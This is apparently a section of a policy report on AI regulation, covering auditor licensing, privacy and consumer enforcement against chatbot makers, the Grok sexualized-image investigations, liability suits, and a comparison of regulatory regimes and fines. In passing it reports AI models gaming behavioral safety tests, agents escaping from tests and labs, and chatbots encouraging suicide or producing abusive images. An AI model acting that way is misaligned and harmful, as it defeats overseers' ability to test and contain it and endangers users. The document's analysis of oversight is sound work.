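### What a good result can hide

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to report its own working conditions. There is no agreed standard for the tests themselves, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to set one for loss-of-control tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that a model may do well on a behavioral test only because training taught it to game that test. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model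 is safe*, also reports widespread questions about the state of the science.

Even a well-designed test covers only a small sample. If an auditor runs 1,000 realistic conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, that would mean about 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Running a million conversations and again finding none would lower the limit to about 30 a day, but only if the conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves as it would with real users.

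That last assumption is becoming less safe. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

There are also too few auditors. METR is now examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its team at Anthropic, one of the world's largest AI companies, has only six people. They can investigate a few questions well, but they can't follow every training run. If METR misjudges something, the same mistake could affect its assessments of both companies.

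### Should auditors need a license?

Critics of Anthropic's leaked bill objected that evaluators would not need a license. Licensing would let a regulator check evaluators' skills, forbid conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of those who approved models carelessly. The regulator could also choose each company's auditor and pay for the work with a levy on developers, so that auditors would not lose income by writing critical reports.

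The main objection is that a licensing authority would have to decide what a competent audit includes now, while the tests are weak. Evaluators would run the approved tests because their licenses depended on it, developers would train their models to pass, and a certificate would reassure politicians and customers more than it should. Local Law 144 shows how this can happen. It centered the audit on the impact ratio, so an auditor can satisfy the law without checking whether the tool rejects older applicants or people with disabilities.

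Cotra's argument supports this objection, although she is not writing about licenses. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, inventing ways to find out whether a danger is real instead of checking a company's claims against a list. She also wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors could copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. METR's November report on Anthropic fell well short of that ideal because of its redactions.

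The objection is convincing against a license that prescribes particular tests, but much weaker against rules on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and publish, and who can end the audit. Legislators can write those rules without knowing the best way to detect a deceptive model. They could let evaluators choose their methods, require them to publish those methods, and let the regulator see the evidence that companies redact from public reports.

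A strict conflict-of-interest rule adopted today might exclude METR for its social ties and Accenture for its business with Anthropic, leaving very few evaluators able to do the audits. It would be wiser to begin with a levy and a legal right of access, and to tighten the conflict rules as more evaluators enter the field.

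## What have regulators and courts done with laws not written for AI?

Outside China, regulators and injured users have taken much more action against generative AI companies under older privacy, consumer, online-safety and product-liability laws than under the new AI statutes. Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, more than a year before the EU published its AI Act. American states are now suing OpenAI and the companies behind the Grok chatbot. But few of these cases have reached a final judgment, and a court has annulled the best-known fine.

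### Italy's privacy cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data and to tell people how they use it. A chatbot developer may use personal data when it trains a model on text about real people and when users type in details about themselves.

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante lifted the ban on April 11 but ordered several changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media, according to PPC Land.

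The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a second campaign, lasting six months. It had found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models, had told users too little, had not checked their ages, had never reported the March fault to the Garante and had failed to carry out the first campaign.

The Court of Rome annulled the entire order on March 18, 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had done any of this. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza* (2026), depended on which regulator had the right to punish the company. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office normally oversees its cross-border data use. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened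 formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main European office.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The court disagreed, holding that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) notes that the accusations remain open and will presumably pass to the Irish regulator.

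The court's rule is clear and easy to apply, but it lets a company change regulators during a case by opening an office. It also sends many cases to Ireland's regulator, which has a poor record of collecting fines. According to PPC Land, the campaign group noyb said in September 2025 that only 0.6% of the fines Ireland had imposed on major companies had been collected, with billions still under appeal.

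The Garante's other main target was Replika, an app that lets users create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante blocked the app in February 2023 and fined its American developer, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. According to the Garante's announcement, Luka had identified no legal basis for its data use and had no way of checking ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka later added an age check, but IAPP explains that a user could enter a false age over 18 and then edit the profile without any further check. Luka had 30 days to fix the age check and the privacy policy, which was available only in English. The Garante also opened an inquiry into how Luka trained the model, and its announcement lists an appeal against the fine as pending.

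The title of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors," which is a little harsh, since Luka's fine had not been annulled. The blocks clearly had a quicker effect than the fines. In both cases the Garante stopped the service first, then spent well over a year working out the penalty.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also got a company to change its practice quickly by asking. In November 2026 it objected to X, Elon Musk's social network, training AI on information about other people that X's agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). A voluntary pause protects people immediately, but it does not establish whether the practice was legal, and X could try to resume it. The commission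 has been discussing agents and training data with several other global companies, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026).

### Grok and the sexualized images

In December 2025, all X users became able to generate and edit images with Grok, the chatbot built into the network. People soon found that they could ask it to undress someone in a photograph. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

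Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January. Its developer, xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), restricted image generation to paying users and then announced further safeguards. Malaysia then restored access. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations the same month, but neither has decided whether X broke the law.

| Authority | First formal step | Result by early December 2026 |
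|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Temporary block, January | Restored access after xAI announced more safeguards |
| Ofcom (UK) | Investigation, January 12 | Narrowed the case in October; no decision |
| European Commission | Investigation, January 26 | No decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, November 23 | In court |

Malaysia could block Grok quickly because officials did not first have to prove that X had managed its risks badly. But the block also cut off people who used Grok harmlessly, and officials had to trust the company's account of its repairs. That trust may have been misplaced, since Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website.

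Ofcom is using the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to have the site blocked.

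The investigation has led to one improvement: X immediately fixed a fault, found by Ofcom, that let some accounts see pornography without proving that the user was an adult. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports that prompted the investigation. In October, Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case for now to concentrate on illegal content. It must still send X its provisional findings and consider X's reply before it can impose a fine.

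The act also limits whom Ofcom can pursue. Ofcom's case covers X but not xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. Ofcom can therefore examine how the images spread on X much more easily than why Grok produced them when asked.

Ofcom has acted faster when a violation is simple to prove. By January 2026 it had issued six fines under the act, including penalties against an AI undressing site that lacked robust age checks, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. An inspector can test an age check quickly, but showing that a large platform's risk assessment was inadequate takes much longer.

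The European Commission is investigating X on a similar basis. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and sets fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks when it added Grok's features.

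Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If X could leave out an integrated chatbot, the duty to assess risks would mean little, because a platform could exclude whichever feature worried it most.

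The Commission has reason to be careful. An earlier case against X, over matters including its blue checkmarks, took two years and ended in a €120 million fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge. A badly prepared Grok decision would face the same opposition. But the Commission could first rule on whether X carried out the required assessment, a narrow question that depends mostly on documents. More than ten months is a long time to leave that question open when the harm includes sexual images of children.

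Vergnolle also doubts that the EU needed a new ban on undressing tools when it had not enforced its existing rules. The delay supports her view, but unlike those rules, the ban applies to an image generator even if its output never appears on a large platform.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, told Grok to "assume good intent," and misled the public in January about their fixes. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation.

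SpaceX Super Intelligence calls such images "abhorrent" and says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has filed at least three lawsuits against users. Three teenage victims in Tennessee are also suing Musk's companies, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Before its stock market listing, SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports.

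### American states sue OpenAI

Consumer protection laws forbid companies to mislead customers or treat them unfairly. An attorney general can use these laws against a chatbot company without showing that it broke an AI statute. Kentucky was the first state to do so when it sued Character Technologies over its Character.AI service in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

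Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, accusing them of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). The state also treats ChatGPT as a defective product, accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without parental consent, and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Altman could be personally liable because Florida's law covers executives who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney. Personal liability may concern a chief executive more than a fine his company can easily afford.

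On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had measures to protect users, according to Fortune.

Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

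None of this is proven. Deception cases are easiest to win against a company that made specific promises, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less about safety. Laws such as California's SB 53 partly solve this problem by requiring large developers to publish safety commitments.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the order under its power to study an industry, so the inquiry involves no accusations and cannot itself end in a fine. However, the FTC can use what it learns to bring cases later.

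### Is a chatbot a product or a speaker?

Because a chatbot is sold like a product but produces words like an author, families who sue over a death face the question of whether the law should treat its output as a product or as speech. Regulators can often avoid this question. American law lets people sue the maker of a defective product, in some cases without proving that the maker was careless. But the First Amendment protects speech, and courts have generally refused to hold publishers liable for the ideas in a book or film.

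The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let product-liability claims proceed if they concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas a character expressed.

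Her distinction lets a court examine how a company designed a chatbot without judging every sentence the chatbot produces. But it will be hard to apply, since design and words are difficult to separate if, for example, a model flatters a suicidal teenager because its developer trained it to please users. The ruling also came before any trial and does not bind other courts.

Garcia's case will not resolve the question, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with cases from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. A settlement can pay a family years before an appeal would end, but it sets no precedent and keeps most of the evidence private. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so the threat of liability and pressure from regulators probably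 changed the product more than the settlements did.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says he breached its terms by getting around its safeguards. The company introduced parental controls that September. By October 2026, it faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

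Causation is the hardest part of such cases. A jury must decide what a conversation contributed to the death of someone who may already have been seriously ill. Complete chat logs help because they record what the chatbot told the user, but they can't show what would have happened without the conversation.

The EU has rewritten its 1985 product-liability law so that software, including AI, counts as a product. The new rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to property, and they let courts order companies to disclose evidence. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so an applicant whom a recruitment tool unfairly rejected would have to rely on other laws.

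### Acting after the harm or before it

The main advantage of older laws is that regulators can use them without waiting for new legislation. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against ChatGPT in ten days, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. General laws also avoid the need to define a frontier model.

Liability can also compensate the people a model harms. The three teenagers in Tennessee could receive damages, whereas a fine imposed by the AI Office does not go to the victims. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them even where no regulator has written a rule, which matters for products that change every few months.

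But a lawsuit usually requires a victim who can prove an injury. Job applicants may never learn that a tool ranked them. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself can sue, but no court can remove every copy. For harms like these, a duty to test the product or block the output beforehand protects people much better than a right to sue.

Liability is least effective at deterring the largest risks. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model that enables a cyberattack causing $100 billion in damage. The developer's owners can lose at most $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent the attack. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

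Another problem is that a near miss, such as an agent escaping from a test and doing little damage, may not harm anyone enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. To get around this, California is suing OpenAI over its escaped agents under public nuisance law, which can support an order to stop a continuing danger as well as a claim for past harm. If the state succeeds, it will have used a law much older than computers to address a risk that SB 53's reporting rules missed. But a judge would then have to decide how a laboratory should contain its agents, with far less technical help than a specialized regulator could have.

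Rules set before harm occurs can make lawsuits more effective. Victims can learn from incident reports whom to sue, and test records can show what a developer knew before it released a model. But a company should not escape liability merely because its chatbot passed the required tests, since it may have known about a defect the tests missed.

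## How do the regimes compare, and what difference have they made?

The EU collects the most evidence about powerful models, and China has the clearest power to keep a chatbot from the public, but no regime reliably does both before a release. So far, the rules have changed what companies publish more than what they build. Most of the big product changes followed a shutdown or a rule that threatened one.

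### One model under five regimes

Suppose a Californian developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue trains a model that exceeds every compute threshold. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and wants to offer the model to the public as a chatbot, including in China. The release is in spring 2027, when New York's law will be in force.

| | Before release | At release | After a serious incident | Who checks | Who can stop the release |
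|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, write a safety framework, test for severe risks | Model report to the AI Office, public summary of training content | Report within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | AI Office can restrict or withdraw the model, but does not have to approve it |
| California | Publish a safety framework, send summaries of internal-use risks | Public transparency report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | Nobody under SB 53 |
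| New York | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody under the RAISE Act |
| US federal | Nothing compulsory; up to 30 days of government access if the developer agrees | Nothing compulsory | No reporting duty in the June order | NSA and CAISI, for volunteers | Commerce Department, through a disputed use of export controls |
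| China | Test the service and file it with the CAC | Display the filing number, label generated content | Stop illegal content, correct the model, tell the authorities | CAC, largely from the company's own tests | CAC |

The Chinese filing is the only step here that routinely delays a launch, yet the developer could complete it without testing whether the model can break into a hospital's computers. The AI Office would get detailed results on that question, but perhaps not until launch day. Federal testers might find out a month earlier if the developer gave them access to the model, and would then have to rely on persuasion or export law to act on what they found.

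The duties overlap more than they appear to in the table. One safety framework can serve both the EU and the American states. Adding China takes much more work, because its tests mostly cover different risks and need their own question banks.

### What the fines amount to

The developer earns about $95,000 a minute, which puts the maximum fines in proportion.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this developer | Time to earn it |
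|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue | $5 billion | 5 weeks |
| EU AI Act, model duties | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| China, companion chatbot rules | 200,000 yuan | About $30,000 | 19 seconds |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,400 | 13 seconds |

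The largest figure comes from a law that Parliament did not write for AI, and it applies only to developers that run a service the law covers. California would have to prove 1,500 violations to match the EU's maximum.

A large fine does little to deter a company that expects never to pay it. Suppose proper testing would delay a release by two weeks and cost the developer $190 million in sales. A company that cared only about money would compare that loss with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Skipping the tests would save money in the EU whenever that chance was below about 13%, and in California even if the fine were certain.

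Breaches of some duties are much easier to detect than others. Outsiders can spot omissions in a published report, as the Midas Project did when it noticed that OpenAI's reports did not mention its risk tiers, but they cannot see whether a company ran its tests honestly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU is somewhat better equipped. Its AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

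Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, the maximum fine would equal about eight weeks of European sales, so an exclusion lasting longer than that would cost more. On September 11, 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. The Commission had not previously done this in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The threat's credibility depends on the Commission's willingness to cut European businesses off from a tool they use every day.

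Regnier also said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order." Such a rebuke requires no proof and cannot be annulled on appeal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A laboratory competing for a small number of researchers may well fear bad publicity more than a $1 million fine.

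Finally, a breach can become evidence in someone else's lawsuit. Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels researcher, pointed out to Soares that under the EU's product-liability rules a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A court would then have to decide whether good intentions are enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape. A developer that had skipped the tests the AI Act requires would have little evidence of such precautions.

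### Training summaries before and after enforcement

The clearest evidence that enforcement changes behavior comes from the requirement that providers publish a summary of each model's training content. The requirement has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for the first year.

During that year, very few companies complied. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models in the EU without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and had found five summaries by January 12, none from a major provider. In late March, the ADAPT Centre reported in *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*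 (2026) that still only four providers had published summaries, all with small or open-source models.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 public summaries five days after the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80, with another 46 apparently missing.

The increase in published summaries is fairly strong evidence that the prospect of fines mattered. The duty alone had produced only a handful in its first eight months, and companies had no obvious reason to fill in an AI Office template except that the law required it. New models must account for part of the increase, and there is no comparison group. But new models don't explain well why large companies published nothing for so long and then rushed to publish around the deadline. About a third of the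 expected summaries were missing in both counts, so compliance is far from complete.

The evidence that anyone benefits is much weaker. Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 checks of whether a summary is clear, complete and usable by someone trying to enforce their rights. The lab applied their method to the larger set and found vague and incomplete information, which limits what copyright holders can do with it. Orr (2026) raises a more basic objection in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*: a list of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. A newspaper might learn that a developer crawled news sites without learning how the developer decided which articles to keep.

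### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

The laws' effect on safety frameworks is harder to judge because companies were writing frameworks before any law required it. Several developers had published one voluntarily since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and many more did so after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. SB 53's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, describe frameworks as an existing industry practice and give as the reason for the law that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The laws therefore did not start the practice, although the approaching rules may have encouraged some of the later frameworks.

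Companies' frameworks were poor when SB 53 took effect. In late 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science does not fully explain the low scores. The scores are a useful baseline, but they do not measure legal compliance, because neither the Code nor SB 53 uses the same criteria. One of the researchers also helped to develop the benchmark.

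Evidence on whether the frameworks improved once they had legal force comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed meaningfully, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI research. It dropped that number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

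Companies also often failed to tell readers what had changed. Zhu found that companies that published some account of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the meaningful changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts. They failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

SB 53 requires companies to justify such changes, so the unexplained share should have fallen in 2026. It was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. These figures don't show that the law has made revisions easier to follow, but eight revisions are too few to show that it failed, and Zhu doesn't claim that it did. A language model also did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently.

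Zhu blames the rules, which let a company justify a revision in a few paragraphs without listing what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every meaningful change and its direction, or a marked-up copy, which Anthropic already publishes for most revisions of its main policy. Either would take companies almost no extra work. The AI Office could also compare the versions itself without a new law, since signatories to the Code already send it each updated framework.

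The laws have produced new documents, including Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which follows SB 53's wording closely, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It is less clear that these documents guide decisions. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. A company can comply with a transparency law by adding a second document that describes what it was already doing. That document helps outsiders check the company's promises, but it does not by itself make a model safer.

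### Have companies reported more incidents?

According to CalMatters (2025), a Stanford group found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents voluntarily before SB 53, and that the average transparency score it gave companies had fallen over the previous year.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, which shows that the EU duty can lead to a report. This is weak evidence that the duty revealed anything new, because OpenAI also disclosed the breach publicly. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, which is evidence against the rule's effectiveness. Nobody outside government can check California's rule in the same way, because companies' reports there are confidential.

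### What changed in the products

The changes easiest to trace to a government came after a shutdown or shortly before a strict deadline. Anthropic built a new filter for Fable while the Commerce Department's restrictions kept the model offline. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they were removing custom agents days before China's companion rules took effect. The timing makes the cause fairly clear in both cases, but it does not prove that either change made users safer.

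A smaller example involves the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for references to the law and found a notice retiring two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to the notice, the developer was retiring them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act and partly to tidy up its range of models, so the law may only have hastened a decision about old products.

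Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Four fifths of those pages included a statement about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or two that did not explain how the owner complied. One owner claimed exemption because the model had used less than 10^23 FLOP, apparently unaware that this figure comes from non-binding guidelines rather than the Act.

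The study suggests that the Act has not yet become part of how ordinary developers document their work. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues contrast this with the EU's data protection law, which developers mention routinely. The study is poor evidence of how many developers break the rules, because a developer can comply without mentioning the Act, and many of the projects on Hugging Face have few or no duties under it.

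Some content labeling also predates the laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that the companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. A marked image in 2026 therefore does not prove that the AI Act worked. The EU's deadline for older systems passed only on December 2, so a fair test would compare how many images carried marks before and after that date, and how many marks survived ordinary editing.

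Some critics worry that the rules will keep products out of Europe. They usually cite Meta, which withheld an advanced multimodal model from the EU in July 2024, according to a Guardian report listed in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). That was a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and data protection law already applied. Meta may have been anticipating the Act, but its decision is not evidence of what compliance costs.

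### Who bears the cost?

Compliance costs burden small firms most when they do not vary with a company's size. If documents, tests and legal advice cost $500,000, that would be about five minutes of revenue for the developer with $50 billion a year, but a tenth of annual revenue for a startup with $5 million.

The frontier laws largely avoid this problem by exempting small companies from their heaviest duties. The training summary is a more interesting test because almost every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one, and small and open-source developers did so months before OpenAI or Google. The AI Office's template is six pages long, so cost does not convincingly explain the large companies' delay, at least for this duty. They may have had more to lose by revealing their sources, or more data to describe.

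The same reasoning does not extend to the rules for high-risk systems, which require far more of the software firm with the recruitment tool. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, so any cost figure published before then is a forecast. The most useful measurement would separate the one-time cost of setting up compliance procedures from the yearly cost of maintaining them, and would compare firms of different sizes that sell similar tools.

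### Do EU rules shape conduct elsewhere?

Companies sometimes apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and other governments sometimes copy the rules. This is called the *Brussels effect*. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) uses the term for the AI Act's reach over foreign firms.

EU rules have made some documents available worldwide. For example, a novelist in Canada can read a training summary that an American company published only because of those rules. The retirement of the Stable Diffusion models also affected users everywhere, because Hugging Face is a global platform. But there is little sign so far that EU rules have changed how leading models behave elsewhere. A safeguard that a company introduced for the EU and then kept in every country would be stronger evidence of a global effect.

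The EU's influence on lawmakers elsewhere varies by subject. South Korea's law is structured much like the AI Act. In the United States, California seems to have more influence than the EU on frontier rules, and Ziosi and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. Colorado tried the EU's approach to high-risk uses, then abandoned it, and one law firm listed the EU's postponement of its own rules among the reasons.

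### Gaps that every regime shares

Some weaknesses appear in all five regimes, so a government cannot fix them by copying a neighbor's law.

The $50 billion developer could use its model internally for months before release, perhaps to write code for the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that such use gets little outside oversight. It recommends that companies disclose what the model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards apply and who is in charge, but share sensitive details only with regulators. California and New York will receive summaries of the risks but cannot stop the use. The AI Office's power over unreleased models is uncertain, the federal framework is voluntary, and China's measures exempt internal use.

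Regulators cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 3 million models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that such platforms automatically check whether a project needs compliance documents and prompt the owner to add them. This would improve the documentation, but regulators still could not recall a dangerous model.

Agents can also cause harm across borders. If an agent that a Californian company was testing on servers in Ireland broke into a hospital in Seoul, no single authority could inspect the laboratory, the servers and the damage. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk. The EU is seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also supports a Canadian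 proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

The last gap makes the others harder to measure. Regulators learned of most of the 2026 incidents, with the exception of RubyGems, because the companies disclosed them. A developer files nothing if it never notices an escape or decides that it was not serious. Victims can provide information independently of the developer, and they often see the damage first. If hospitals, software registries and other targets reported suspected AI agents to the same authority as the developers, officials could compare the two sets of reports and ask a company why it had reported three incidents when its victims had reported seven.
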